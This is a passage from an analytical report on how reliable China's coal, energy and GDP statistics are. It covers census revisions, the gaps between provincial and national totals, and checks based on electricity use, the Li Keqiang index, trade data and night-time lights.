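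Scientists measure the amount of carbon dioxide in the air directly, so the revision did not change that figure. If China had emitted more than they had thought, forests and oceans must have absorbed more, or emissions elsewhere must have been lower.

### The dispute over carbon in Chinese coal

In the same year, however, a paper in *Nature* by Zhu Liu and colleagues claimed that other researchers had overestimated China's emissions by up to 14%, partly because Chinese coal contains less carbon per tonne than the usual international values imply. Fei Teng, a climate researcher, and a co-author named Zhu objected to the paper's figure for carbon per tonne and to its failure to allow for changes in coal quality over time.

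Most of this disagreement comes from measuring coal in tonnes, since a tonne with more ash and moisture holds less heat and carbon. In *New dynamics of energy use and CO2 emissions in China*, Liu, Zheng and Zhang (2018) put the average heat content of Chinese coal at 20.95 gigajoules per tonne, against an international value of 29.3. Applying the international value to Chinese tonnages overstates the energy, and with it the carbon, by 40%. Liu and colleagues also let the heat content vary from year to year, arguing that it fell between 2005 and 2011 because buyers take worse coal when supplies are short.

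The two sides were much closer on carbon per unit of energy. The value that Korsbakken and colleagues took from the *Nature* paper was within 0.1% of one in the Chinese government's own greenhouse gas inventory. The two sources differed more on how much of the carbon burns, with 92% in the paper and 94.3% in the inventory. Korsbakken and colleagues recalculated the addition for 2013 with every combination in the disputed ranges, and it stayed between 895 million and 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so either side's figures for coal quality give about the same result.

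The revision weakened the claim in *Nature* that earlier estimates were too high, because Liu and colleagues had submitted their paper before the new energy data came out. But they had used apparent consumption rather than reported use, so their energy data already included the unassigned coal and needed a smaller correction than the 11% applied to NBS's consumption figures.

Liu and colleagues later defended that choice, noting that apparent consumption had turned out closer to the revised official totals (a difference of −3% to +2%) than to the old ones. The choice was sensible in 2015, but the later agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because NBS itself builds its national totals mainly from supply data.

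### Growth rates moved less than levels

By the end of 2015, many people wanted to know whether China's coal use had really stopped growing, or whether revisions after the next census would show that it had kept growing. Korsbakken and colleagues looked at how NBS had revised annual growth rates after each of the three censuses. For 2001 to 2013, the average revision was +0.38 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. Of 32 revised growth rates, 11 went down. The largest single change was 4.9 points.

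Statisticians can undercount coal consumption by a wide margin and still get its growth rate nearly right, provided the share they miss stays about the same from year to year. Suppose a country burns 100 units of coal one year and 102 the next. If its statisticians miss 12% both times, they record 88 and then 89.8, and growth comes out at the correct 2%. If they miss 12% in the first year and 13% in the second, they record 88 and 88.7, and growth appears to be 0.8%.

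That condition did not hold in the late 1990s, when a large amount of coal disappeared from the records within a few years because of the order to close small mines. Korsbakken and colleagues left those years out of their average because they did not consider them typical. Including them raises the standard deviation from 0.93 to 1.29 points. Their finding is therefore a good guide to ordinary undercounting, but not to periods when a policy change gives people a new reason to hide coal.

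Small revisions to growth rates may mean only that NBS never had the means to discover larger errors, because a smooth extrapolation between censuses leaves the old growth rates nearly unchanged. Korsbakken and colleagues acknowledged that they knew too little about the bureau's method to calculate proper confidence intervals, and called their error ranges indicative.

Industrial output data provide some outside evidence on coal use in 2014. Crude steel output rose by 1.1% that year and cement by 3.0%, while coke output fell by 0.4% and thermal power generation by 0.3%. Coal use had usually grown more slowly than output of these products, so flat coal use that year was plausible. In the first nine months of 2015, output of steel, cement, coke and thermal power all fell, and the China Coal Industry Association estimated that coal use had dropped by 4.6%. A calculation from production, trade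 and partial stock data gave a drop of 5.2%, but it used some of the association's numbers, so it was not fully independent.

### The censuses for 2018 and 2023

Fridley expected no further surprise on the scale of 2015, because NBS had by then counted energy use below the county level twice. NBS has since held two more censuses, for 2018 and 2023. Enumerators again collected data on energy production and consumption in the 2023 census, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 1)*. The National Bureau of Statistics of China (2024) then raised its GDP figure for 2023 by 2.7%, partly because of the census and partly because it changed how it values housing.

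A modest correction to GDP doesn't show that the correction to energy was also modest. Testing Fridley's forecast requires comparing the energy total first published for each census year with the total revised after the census. For 2013, the total rose from 3.75 billion tce to 4.17 billion. Without the same comparison for 2018 and 2023, it is uncertain whether the corrections have shrunk.

Later data suggest that coal use did level off from around 2014, and that growth resumed several years later. Liu and colleagues reported that coal use declined after 2013 and then rebounded by an estimated 4.8% in 2018, without passing its earlier peak. In a 2026 article, the National Bureau of Statistics of China (NBS) put total energy use in 2025 at 6.17 billion tce, 24.2% more than in 2020, and coal's share at 51.4%, down from 56.7%. These figures imply that coal supplied about 2.82 billion tce in 2020,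 almost exactly the revised figure for 2013, and 3.17 billion in 2025. The comparison with 2013 is rough because NBS may have changed that year's figure again since 2015.

The problem with units also persists. NBS reported that coal use grew by an average of 3.5% a year between 2020 and 2025, but the totals and shares in the same article imply 2.4%. The higher rate is probably based on tonnes.

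## The gap between provincial and national totals

Each province draws up an energy balance in the same format as the national one, so the provinces' coal figures should add up to the national total. Until 2013 they added up to far more. Guan and colleagues calculated China's carbon dioxide emissions for 1997 to 2010 twice, once from the national balances and once from those of 30 provinces (all but Tibet). Both sets list 18 types of fuel in physical units, and the researchers applied the same emission factors to both, so any difference had to come from the energy data. For 2010 the national data gave 7.69 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and the provincial data 9.08 billion, a difference about equal to Japan's annual emissions.

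| 2010 | National | Sum of provinces | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | 7,693 | 9,084 | 18% |
| All energy (million tce) | 3,249 | 3,895 | 20% |
| Raw coal (million tonnes) | 3,163 | 3,910 | 24% |
| Crude oil (million tonnes) | 429 | 441 | 3% |
| Natural gas (billion cubic metres) | 94 | 112 | 19% |

Coal accounted for 71% of the gap in emissions. Natural gas accounted for only 2% because China burned so little of it, but its provincial and national figures still differed by 19%. Gas is metered, so metering alone doesn't make the two sets of figures agree.

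### Where the figures disagreed

Manufacturing accounted for 37% of the 747 million tonnes of coal in dispute, coal washing for another 37% and heating plants for 14%. Power stations, which burn more coal than any other sector, accounted for only 2%, or about 15 million tonnes.

Hong and colleagues compared five official versions of China's energy use: the sum of the provincial figures, the national figures as first published, and the national figures as revised after each of the first three economic censuses. The difference between the highest and lowest versions was largest in 2011, at 646 million tce, or 16.9% of the average of the five. This difference reflects NBS's revisions to its own figures as well as the gap between provincial and national totals, but the provincial sum was generally the highest version.

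| Difference between highest and lowest version | 1996–2003 average | 2004–2012 average | 2013 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All energy (million tce) | 133 (9.0%) | 449 (14.5%) | 62 (1.5%) |
| Coal (million tce) | 147 (14.2%) | 428 (19.4%) | 194 (6.7%) |

The versions for 2012 differed by 45% for coal burned in industry, 47% for coal burned in homes and 38% for coal burned to supply heat. The resulting estimates of carbon dioxide from power stations differed by less than 3%.

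The gap also narrowed in census years. Guan and colleagues found that the gap in emissions fell from 10% in 2003 to 5% in 2004, the year the first census covered, and then grew to 18% by 2010. Hong and colleagues found smaller differences in all three census years than in the years just before them, and also suspected that NBS had undercounted growing small firms between censuses.

### Double counting, conversion factors and small mines

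NBS has offered two explanations for the gap. One, given in its energy yearbooks, is that the provinces and the national office used different factors to convert fuels into tce. Guan and colleagues pointed out that different factors would change the energy figures but not the tonnages, which were 24% apart. *New provincial CO2 emission inventories in China based on apparent energy consumption*, by Shan, Liu and colleagues, still lists differing statistical standards and misused units among the possible causes. Unit errors can distort tonnages too, but they would have had to be mostly in one direction to produce a gap this large.

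NBS's other explanation was double counting. Suppose a company burns a million tonnes of coal at a factory in Hebei and another million at a factory in Shandong. If Hebei records the whole company's use and Shandong records only its own factory's, the two provinces report three million tonnes for a company that burned two million. The provinces' coal trade data show signs of such errors. Hong and colleagues note that the provinces' recorded purchases from each other exceeded their recorded sales, though the two totals should match.

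Double counting probably happened, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. For it to do so, about a fifth of the coal in the provinces' 2010 figures would have had to be duplicates. China's large power companies run plants in many provinces, so counting firms twice should also have inflated the provincial figures for power-station coal, but those showed hardly any gap. Ma, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining sectoral discrepancies between national and provincial statistics in China*, traced most of the energy gap to industry. They concluded that double counting and differences in coverage and data collection could not explain it.

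Carelessness explains some of the smaller discrepancies. Wang and Chandler looked at coal that factories used as a raw material in 2008, much of it to make ammonia. The provincial figures added up to 50.4 million tonnes, a third more than the national figure of 37.6 million. Guangdong reported using 4 million tonnes of such coal but made only about 0.1 million tonnes of ammonia, while Shandong made 6 million tonnes of ammonia and reported using none. Guangdong might have used the coal to make something else, and Shandong might have made its ammonia from another raw material. But apparently nobody had run an automatic check, which would have flagged both figures.

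Unreported small mines explain another part of the problem. In 2009, the provinces together reported using 3,512 million tonnes of raw coal, but their recorded supply, including imports, was only 2,990 million. Guan and colleagues thought that small mines missing from the records had probably dug most of the other 522 million tonnes. According to Wang and Chandler, when the government ordered small mines to close around 2000, local statistical offices assumed they had closed and stopped counting their output without checking. The coal could therefore have gone unrecorded without anyone concealing it.

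However, mines missing from the statistics make recorded coal supply too low, while the provincial and national figures that differ are for consumption. The missing mines can help explain that gap only if provincial offices counted the small factories that burned the coal and NBS did not. They also can't explain why the provinces reported producing 9% more crude oil and 28% more natural gas in 2010 than the national figures showed.

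### Overstated output

Ma and colleagues, like Guan and colleagues, put much of the blame on competition for promotion. Local leaders are promoted partly for their area's GDP growth, which gives them a reason to overstate industrial output. They may then have to overstate energy use to match.

The GDP figures had a similar gap. The provinces' total exceeded national GDP by about 9% in 2010 and 11% in 2012. In *Why doesn’t the sum equal the parts in China’s provincial statistics?*, the consultants Goodman and Yang (2015) put the 2013 gap at 10.6%, with a provincial total of 62.9 trillion yuan and a national figure of 56.88 trillion. NBS checks the underlying survey returns against censuses and administrative records, such as vehicle registrations and land sales, rather than simply adding up local GDP figures. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues,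 2019) found that NBS's adjustments had averaged 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s. On the production side, the whole discrepancy came from industry, the same sector that Ma and colleagues identified for energy.

Wang and Chandler knew of no reported case of outright manipulation when they wrote in 2011, but several provinces have since admitted to it. Local governments in Liaoning, a north-eastern industrial province, falsified economic data from 2011 to 2014 and overstated their fiscal revenues by at least 20%, according to state media reports summarised in China Briefing's *China’s Official Statistics*. One county overstated its 2013 revenue by 127%. Inner Mongolia and Tianjin's Binhai district admitted to similar falsification in early 2018.

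These admissions concern financial figures, and whether officials inflated energy figures to match is less certain. Guan and colleagues found that provincial and national figures for cement, pig iron and steel in 2010 agreed to within 2 or 3%. They took this as a sign that provinces had over-reported energy use, because the provincial figures showed much more coal use than the national ones but about the same output of the products that need coal most. But the figures would look the same if small factories missed by NBS had burned the extra coal to make other things, such as textiles.

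Bloomberg Economics later compared the provinces' output with their energy use and found that the provinces had consistently overstated GDP from 2011 to 2015, according to Gulf Times' *China 2015 GDP puffed up by fake economic data*. This comparison can detect inflated GDP only if the energy figures are not inflated by as much, so if Bloomberg was right, the provinces exaggerated their energy use less than their GDP, if at all.

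### Energy-saving targets

From 2006, provincial officials also had a reason to report lower energy use. The central government set a target of cutting energy use per unit of GDP by 20% between 2005 and 2010, and divided it among the provinces. It was what Chinese officials call a veto target in performance reviews, so missing it could outweigh success on other measures.

A province could lower its reported energy use per unit of GDP by overstating its GDP, understating its current energy use, or both. This is a problem for the theory that provinces inflated energy to match GDP. A province that exaggerated its GDP by 10% and did not change its energy figure would appear to use 9% less energy per unit of GDP, which would help it meet its target. It would have had reason to inflate energy as well only if it feared that an implausible ratio would attract attention. That fear would have been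 reasonable, since NBS checked provincial GDP growth against electricity use, tax revenue and the movement of goods.

A province could also meet the target by revising its 2005 energy use upward. Suppose it used 100 units of energy in 2005 and 136 in 2010, while its GDP grew by 60%. Its energy use per unit of GDP then fell to 0.85 of the 2005 level (136 divided by 160), a cut of 15%. If the province raises its 2005 energy use to 106.25 and leaves the 2010 figure alone, the cut becomes 20%.

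After the 2008 census, NBS and the provinces revised their figures for earlier years, including 2005, the base year for the 2010 target. In *Biased data revisions*, Ma and Zheng (2018) compared provinces that had an incentive to bias these revisions with a control group that did not. Their results suggest that some provinces in the first group raised their 2005 energy use to reach the target numerically. They argued that revisions to historical data were particularly easy to bias because provinces reported on themselves and hardly anyone checked.

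Energy-saving targets could therefore push reported energy use down in the current year and up in the base year. They would not simply lead provinces to undercount, and the gap between provincial and national totals did widen between 2006 and 2010.

NBS's revision after the same census also helped with the national target, according to earlier research cited by Hong and colleagues. This may be because, by Wang and Chandler's figures, NBS raised its figures for energy use by 5.3% for 2005 but by only about 2% for 2008, which reduced the recorded growth over those three years by roughly 3%. The difference could easily have been unintentional, since the first figure for 2008 may have left out less energy use.

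### How the coal gap closed

The provincial-national gap in coal use was 24% in 2012, but Korsbakken and colleagues found that it had almost disappeared for 2013. After the third census, NBS raised its national figures for 2012 and earlier, but the provinces did not revise theirs. The 2012 figures therefore give a rough estimate of how much of the gap was due to national undercounting.

NBS first put coal consumption in 2012 at about 3,500 million tonnes, so a gap of 24% means the provinces' total was about 4,340 million. NBS then raised the national figure to about 4,100 million, which cut the gap from 840 million tonnes to 240 million, or 6%. If the revised national figure is right, undercounting by NBS accounted for about 70% of the original gap and overcounting by the provinces for the other 30%. For 2010, Hong and colleagues calculated that the gap in carbon dioxide emissions was 1,283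 million tonnes before the third census and 548 million after it. The revision removed 57% of that gap, so by the same reasoning NBS accounted for a smaller share than in 2012.

This weakens Ma and colleagues' 2014 conclusion, reached before the revision, that differences in statistical coverage did not explain the gap. Coverage now looks like the largest single cause. They may still have been right about the rest of the gap. Double counting, overstated output and biased revisions could easily account for a few hundred million tonnes, but these totals do not show how much each contributed.

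The provinces did not revise their old figures, so their data now show a false drop in 2013. According to the provincial balances, China's energy use fell by 0.4% that year, while GDP grew by 7.7% and the revised national balance showed energy use rising by 3.7%. Hong and colleagues thought the provinces had probably adopted the census results for 2013 without applying them to earlier years. Korsbakken and colleagues found that growth in the provinces' total matched national growth fairly well in most other years, so the provincial series is a better guide to trends before or after 2013 than to trends that span it.

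The gap may also have closed less than it seems. Hong and colleagues found a difference of 194 million tce, or 6.7%, in coal for 2013, even though the figures for all energy differed by only 62 million tce. Differences in other fuels must have offset most of the difference in coal. Korsbakken and colleagues probably found a smaller gap because they compared tonnes of coal. If the tonnages agreed but the energy content did not, NBS's old explanation about conversion factors would be a good one for this remaining gap, though it was a poor one for the much larger gap in 2010.

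### Why agreement proves little

In 2013 the gap between provincial and national totals closed for coal but not for GDP. If provinces had been inflating their energy figures mainly to match their GDP, the coal gap should have stayed open too. The sudden agreement on coal suggests that NBS and the provinces used the same census to reconcile their energy accounts separately from GDP.

After 2013, the provincial and national coal figures were no longer independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are correct. NBS reviews the energy accounts that each province sends it, and both levels had drawn on the same count of businesses. Hong and colleagues noticed that some provinces reported a statistical difference of exactly zero, which probably means that someone had adjusted supply or use until they matched. They also warned that a small difference between official versions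 does not mean a small error. Their method finds no real disagreement for the years before 1996 because there were no annual provincial figures to compare with the national ones.

Even when the provincial and national totals agree for sound reasons, the figures for individual provinces can be badly wrong. Shan and colleagues recalculated each province's 2012 emissions from its supply of fuel rather than its reported use. The provincial figures added up to 8,583 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, only 3% above a national estimate made in the same way. But Henan's emissions were 550 million tonnes when calculated from use and 415 million from supply, while Fujian's were 170 million from use and 203 million from supply. The supply figures can't all be correct either, because they imply that Henan's emissions fell by 24% in 2008 and then rose by 43% in 2009, which is hard to believe of a province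 with about a hundred million people.

The same caution applies to GDP. After the provincial scandals, NBS took over the calculation of provincial GDP, so provinces can no longer publish their own inflated totals. Provincial and national GDP now agree largely because one office produces both. Holz (2014) found that NBS could manipulate GDP data in some virtually undetectable ways, but also found few statistical anomalies. For example, the official figures follow Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many kinds of genuine data. He concluded that NBS either did not falsify the data significantly or knew about such regularities and allowed for them when falsifying data.

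### The gap for electricity

The National Energy Administration put China's electricity use at 4,960 TWh in 2012, according to Shine's *China posts slower power consumption growth in 2012* (2013), and at 10,368 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). Calculating the gap between provincial and national totals for either year would also require every province's total for that year. Research on the gap has concentrated on fuels, so this report has no electricity figure to compare with the 24% gap for coal in 2012 and has to compare the two using indirect evidence.

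Most of that evidence suggests a much smaller gap. China generates most of its electricity from coal, and the provincial and national figures for power-station coal were close even in 2010 and 2012, when those for industrial coal were far apart. If the provinces had reported much more generation than the national accounts showed, they would probably have reported more power-station coal too. This agreement is also more informative than the one for 2013, because most of the other coal figures still disagreed in 2010 and 2012.

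The second census supports the same conclusion. It led NBS to raise its figure for industry's final coal use in 2007 by 20.5% but leave the figure for total final electricity use unchanged. NBS reassigned about 5 million tce of electricity from industry and farming to households, so the electricity total seems to have been more reliable than the breakdown by user.

Under the current rules, provincial bureaus take their monthly electricity totals from grid and power companies, which makes them less likely to count a factory twice. They may not have done so in the years of the large coal gap, because in 2011 Wang and Chandler were still recommending that statisticians replace enterprise surveys with utilities' metered data. The 19% gap for natural gas is another reason not to rely too heavily on metering as an explanation, since gas companies also meter their sales.

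A gap of a few percent at most between the provincial and national totals would fit this evidence, but that is a judgement rather than a measurement. Even a one percent gap would be a lot of electricity, since one percent of China's use in 2025 is 104 TWh, an average of about 12 GW. Perfect agreement between the totals would not rule out false returns from individual plants, because both totals would include them. Power-industry executives described such returns in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2012).

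## The Li Keqiang index: electricity as a check on GDP

Many economists who distrust China's GDP figures trust its electricity figures enough to use them as a check. The best-known such check is named after Li Keqiang. On 12 March 2007 Li, then Communist Party secretary of Liaoning and later premier, had dinner with the American ambassador in Beijing, and the embassy cabled an account to Washington. According to the cable, which Scoop's *Cablegate* reproduces in full, Li said that GDP figures were "man-made" and therefore unreliable, and added with a smile that they were "for reference only". To follow Liaoning's economy he looked instead at electricity consumption, rail cargo volume and bank lending.

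Li gave reasons for trusting two of the three indicators. Railways charge by weight, so somebody has to weigh the cargo, and banks charge interest, so they have to know how much they have lent. The cable gives no reason for trusting the electricity figures, though a similar one applies, since customers pay for metered power.

People have since read more into the conversation than the cable supports. Li spoke almost entirely in Chinese, so "man-made" is the embassy's translation. He was describing how he judged one province, not the whole country, and he offered no formula. Clark and colleagues, for example, call him a provincial governor and write that he used a simple average of the three growth rates, but the cable identifies him as party secretary and mentions no average. Li also didn't say how inaccurate he thought the GDP figures were. The cable puts Liaoning's growth in 2006 at 12.8%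 and the rise in its electricity use at 10%, a difference that could easily arise without falsification.

### Turning three indicators into one number

Marketplace (2010) and other outlets reported the remarks in December 2010, after WikiLeaks published the cable. The Economist combined the three indicators into a national index that year. *Qiang Ker-ching*, which the magazine published as Li was leaving office in 2023, recalled that it "thought it would be fun". Bloomberg then gave a version its own ticker. The index usually weights growth in the three indicators at 40% for electricity use, 40% for outstanding bank loans and 20% for rail freight. CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, attributes these weights to The Economist's index, while Clark and colleagues attribute them to Bloomberg's.

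The growth rates for 2015 are in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué* for 2015 (2016). Electricity use rose by 0.5%, loans rose by 13.4% and rail freight fell by 11.9%. The index is therefore

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 13.4 + 0.2 × (−11.9) = 3.2%

Reported GDP growth was 6.9%, more than twice as much. The table repeats the calculation for 2025, using the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué* for 2025 (2026). It also shows the results with equal weights and with the weights that Clark and colleagues estimated from satellite images of lights at night.

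| Growth, % | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Electricity use | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Bank loans | 13.4 | 6.2 |
| Rail freight (tonnes) | −11.9 | 2.0 |
| **Index, usual weights (40/40/20)** | **3.2** | **4.9** |
| Index, equal weights | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Index, night-light weights (33% electricity, 59% loans, 8% rail) | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| **Reported GDP** | **6.9** | **5.0** |

For 2015, the index ranges from almost no growth to slightly more than the reported GDP growth, depending on how its three official components are weighted. With the usual weights, it drops to 2.8% if rail freight is measured in tonne-kilometres, which fell by 13.7%, and rises to about 3.5% if lending includes only loans in yuan. It would be a mistake to read the index as a more honest estimate of GDP growth than the official one, because it was never calibrated to equal GDP growth, and one of its components, lending, isn't adjusted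 for inflation.

The index became popular while it supported the sceptics. CME Group noted that China's 2015 slowdown looked much worse by this measure than in official GDP. But by November 2016 Bloomberg's version had climbed to a three-year high, according to The China Project's *Li Keqiang Index jumps as China's old economy roars back* (2016). Official GDP growth has been far steadier than the index, and sceptics and defenders of the official figures disagree about whether this is evidence against GDP or against the index.

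In 2024 electricity use grew by 6.8%, while reported GDP grew by 5.0%. People who took the weak electricity figure for 2015 as proof that GDP was overstated should, by the same reasoning, have concluded that it was understated in 2024, but few did. Macrobond's *Assessing China's economic health beyond GDP* also describes a period in which the whole index indicated a stronger economy than GDP did.

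For 2025, the latest full year, the index and GDP agree almost exactly. This supports the GDP figure less than it appears to, because the index barely reflected China's housing slump. Investment in property development fell by 17.2% that year and cement output by 6.9%.

### How honest figures can diverge

MacroBusiness' *Is China rebalancing or just slowing?* (2014) quotes two economists at the research firm Gavekal, Chen Long and Andrew Batson, who thought people had "severely abused" the index. They found that growth in electricity use mostly followed the volatile metals industry. Rail freight was closely related to electricity use because the railways mainly carried coal, which went largely to power stations. On this view, 60% of the index measures heavy industry, some of it twice, and almost none of the index measures consumer spending. The Heritage Foundation had already objected, soon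 after the cable came out, that Li's method put too much weight on industry.

The transport figures for 2015 support this. The fall in rail freight took 2.4 points off the index, but railways carried only 8% of China's freight by weight that year, and total freight rose by 0.2%. Air passenger traffic, which Rawski had used to argue that growth nearly stopped in 1998, rose by about 15% measured in passenger-kilometres.

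Services use much less electricity than industry for each yuan of output, so an economy can grow quickly without using much more power. Suppose industry produces 40% of a country's GDP and uses 70% of its electricity, services produce 60% and use 15%, and households use the remaining 15%. If industry grows by 1%, services by 10% and household use by 3%, and nobody becomes more efficient, GDP grows by 6.4% and electricity use by about 2.7%. Services made up just over half of China's GDP for the first time in 2015. They made up about 40% of Liaoning's GDP when Li was party secretary there, which is one reason his indicators suited that province better than they suit the country today.

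But the shift to services does not explain the 2015 figures very well. NBS reported growth of 8.3% in services and 6.0% in industry and construction. If each sector had used as much electricity per unit of output as in 2014, each would have needed at least 6% more power, but total use rose by 0.5%. Most of the difference must have arisen within industry. Some of it could have come from a shift from steel and cement to electronics, since steel output fell by 2.2% while value added in high-technology manufacturing rose by 10.2%.

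However, NBS also reported that value added in the six most energy-intensive industries rose by 6.3%. It reported a 6.5% rise for makers of non-metallic mineral products, a group that includes cement, in a year when cement output fell by 5.3%. They may have made more glass and ceramics, or better ones. It seems at least as likely that the electricity figure was about right and NBS overstated real industrial growth. That wouldn't require anyone to have invented output. Real growth is growth in money terms minus inflation, so underestimating inflation is enough to overstate it. Stephen Green, an economist at Standard Chartered, argued that NBS had done this, according to Quartz's *Maybe China's GDP data isn't fake after all*.

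Like the shift to services, greater efficiency lets GDP grow faster than electricity use. A factory that replaces old motors can produce more with the same electricity. Electrification has the opposite effect, because a driver who trades a petrol car for an electric one uses more electricity without necessarily adding to GDP. China had 12.57 million more electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles on its roads at the end of 2025 than a year before. If each uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours a year, a rough assumption, they add about 31 TWh, or 0.3% of national use. Cars alone explain little of a year like 2024, but factories and homes have also been switching from coal and gas to electricity.

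Weather can matter as much as any of these in a single year. A heatwave that raises electricity use by 10% for two months adds 1.7% to the annual total, which is about the difference between electricity and GDP growth in 2024. If the next summer is mild, that increase is reversed.

The Economist conceded that electricity use per unit of GDP was falling but thought the index could still work. If the ratio falls by about the same amount every year, an unusually large or small rise in electricity use still indicates a boom or a slump. This argument holds only if the trend is steady, but official figures show that electricity use per unit of GDP fell by 6% in 2015, rose by 1.7% in 2024 and stayed level in 2025.

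During the covid-19 pandemic, shops, airlines and the property market suffered far more than factories did, so electricity and rail freight dropped much less than the economy as a whole. The Economist judged that this, rather than efficiency, had "really" broken the index. A broader tracker did better, matching the slump and recovery in official GDP. *Verifying China's COVID-19 Recovery Using the FRBSF China CAT* (Beauregard, Fernald and Spiegel, 2020) found that activity in the first quarter of 2020 plunged to 6.4 standard deviations below its trend level of a year earlier, but was only 0.1 below trend by the end of the third quarter. Because the tracker measures distance from a trend, it cannot show whether the trend itself is right.

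### Tests against trade data

In *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures*, Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel (2013), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, examined whether China's economy had slowed more in 2012 than official figures showed. They combined Li's three indicators into a single series using principal components, a method that finds the weighted combination that best captures how several indicators move together. They built a second series the same way from five other indicators: consumer sentiment, new floor space, raw materials use, air passengers and the value of new housing construction. They then estimated how each series was related to official GDP growth from early 2000 to the third quarter of 2009, and used that relationship to predict growth through the end of 2012.

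The predictions implied a slightly sharper slowdown than China reported for the third quarter of 2012 and slightly faster growth than it reported for the fourth, but neither difference was large by statistical standards. Official growth had slowed from about 9¼% in 2010 and 2011 to a bit under 8% in 2012, and the researchers found no sign that the real slowdown was worse.

All eight indicators came from Chinese authorities, so the researchers repeated the exercise with trade figures from other countries. The United States, the European Union and Japan together bought about half of China's goods exports and supplied about a third of its imports, and their customs offices had no stake in China's growth rate. The trade figures also predicted a slowdown roughly like the official one. The prediction errors were sometimes large for GDP and smaller for industrial production, which, like the trade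 figures, covers only physical goods.

The method used by Fernald and colleagues can show that official statistics have become less reliable, but not that they were reliable to begin with. Suppose true growth in three years is 6%, 8% and 10%, but officials add two points each year and report 8%, 10% and 12%. A model fitted to the reported figures will also be two points too high, and it will predict those figures correctly for as long as officials keep adding the same amount. Fernald and colleagues said that their results were not evidence of the long-term accuracy of Chinese GDP.

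*Is China Fudging its Figures?*, a later paper by Fernald and two colleagues, used other countries' exports to China as a yardstick and compared how well GDP and various Chinese indicators followed them. The best combination was electricity, rail freight, raw materials supply and retail sales, and adding GDP to these four improved the match only slightly. GDP became markedly more informative after 2008.

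This result matters for electricity as well as GDP, because the test compared the electricity figures, along with the rest, against a foreign measure. If officials had been making up the electricity series, it would be surprising to find it in the best combination. But the test covers only ups and downs, so electricity figures that were 5% too low every year would still have passed.

### Tests against lights at night

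Clark and colleagues, two of them at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used satellite measurements of night-time light to decide how much weight to give each of Li's indicators. They did not use light as a direct measure of growth. National growth in light has varied widely, partly because a more sensitive satellite went up in 2010, and it shows no correlation with official GDP growth over time. Instead, they compared provinces within each year, so that a change of satellite affected all of them at once.

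Their reasoning was that errors in the light data come from weather and ageing sensors, whereas errors in economic data come from people. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, an indicator can follow the lights closely only by following real activity. They took data on 27 provinces or groups of provinces from 2004 to 2013 and removed fixed differences between provinces and changes common to all of them in a given year. They then estimated how much of the growth in light went with each indicator, holding the other two constant:

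| One extra percentage point of growth in | Extra growth in light (points) | Share of the total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Electricity production | 0.153 | 33% |
| Rail freight | 0.035 | 8% |
| Bank loans | 0.275 | 59% |

The shares are the weights that best predict true growth if the assumption about errors holds. The estimated shares differed significantly from equal weights, and in a version that also included GDP, they differed significantly from the usual 40/40/20 as well.

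Clark and colleagues converted the weighted average into a growth rate by scaling it to match official GDP growth between 2005 and 2012, then extended it to later years. For the last quarter of 2015, when newspapers were discussing a possible hard landing, they estimated growth of 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1% to 9.2%. The official rate, expressed in the same way, was 6.6%. Most private forecasters had estimated growth below the official rate. For the third quarter, when the official rate was 6.9%, Barclays and Capital Economics estimated growth of between 4.8% and 5.5%, and Lombard Street Research, using a different measure of inflation, estimated 3%.

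The high estimate comes almost entirely from bank lending, which kept growing in 2015 while freight collapsed. This is a weakness because a loan that helps an ailing steelworks pay its old debts adds to total lending without adding to output. In later work, Clark, Pinkovskiy and another colleague replaced lending with M2, a broad measure of the money supply, because the bank figures did not reflect a government crackdown on lending outside the banks. M2 also became misleading at the end of 2022, when people hoarded cash.

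The assumption about errors is also doubtful for electricity, because street lamps and shop signs run on it. A city that leaves more lights on uses more electricity and is brighter, even if its economy is no bigger. Clark and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which shared errors explain the whole link between electricity and light. The weight on electricity turned sharply negative, and the weight on loans rose. Their finding that growth did not collapse still held in this case, but their support for electricity as an indicator did not. They thought the truth lay between their original assumption and this extreme.

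Their estimate also depends on how they use the three indicators. A simple average of the three implied growth of 6.3% for the same quarter, and adding provincial GDP to that average lowered the figure to 5.9%. They also took the level of growth from official GDP, so a constant exaggeration would have carried over into their estimate, and the San Francisco test would have missed it too. Their work is good evidence against a sudden collapse in late 2015 but poor evidence that China was growing faster than it reported.

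### Who exaggerated, and when

The political scientist Jeremy Wallace used electricity to study when provinces exaggerate GDP growth, not by how much. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), he reasoned that provincial officials gain most from a good GDP figure when the leadership is changing, while electricity figures attract less attention. If officials reported GDP honestly, the difference between growth in GDP and growth in electricity use should not depend on the political calendar, but Wallace found that it grew in years of leadership turnover.

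This design avoids many of the problems with the index. In a province with a large service sector, GDP may always grow faster than electricity, but that does not explain why the gap should widen when the province's leaders change. New leaders may change what a province builds and produces, but exaggeration seems a more likely explanation. Liaoning and other provinces also later admitted that they had falsified economic data, which fits this explanation. If officials also inflated electricity figures to make GDP look plausible, Wallace's comparison would understate the exaggeration.

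NBS adjusts the figures that provinces report, so provincial exaggeration need not reach the national figure. In their 2019 study of the national accounts, Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song examined whether these adjustments were large enough. They estimated the output of industrial and other firms from value-added tax records, and made a second set of estimates from local indicators that officials have less reason to alter, including electricity use and night-time lights. Both sets of estimates suggested that local exaggeration grew after 2008 and that NBS did not increase its adjustment to match. The researchers concluded that true annual national growth in the years up to 2016 was nearly two percentage points below the official rate.

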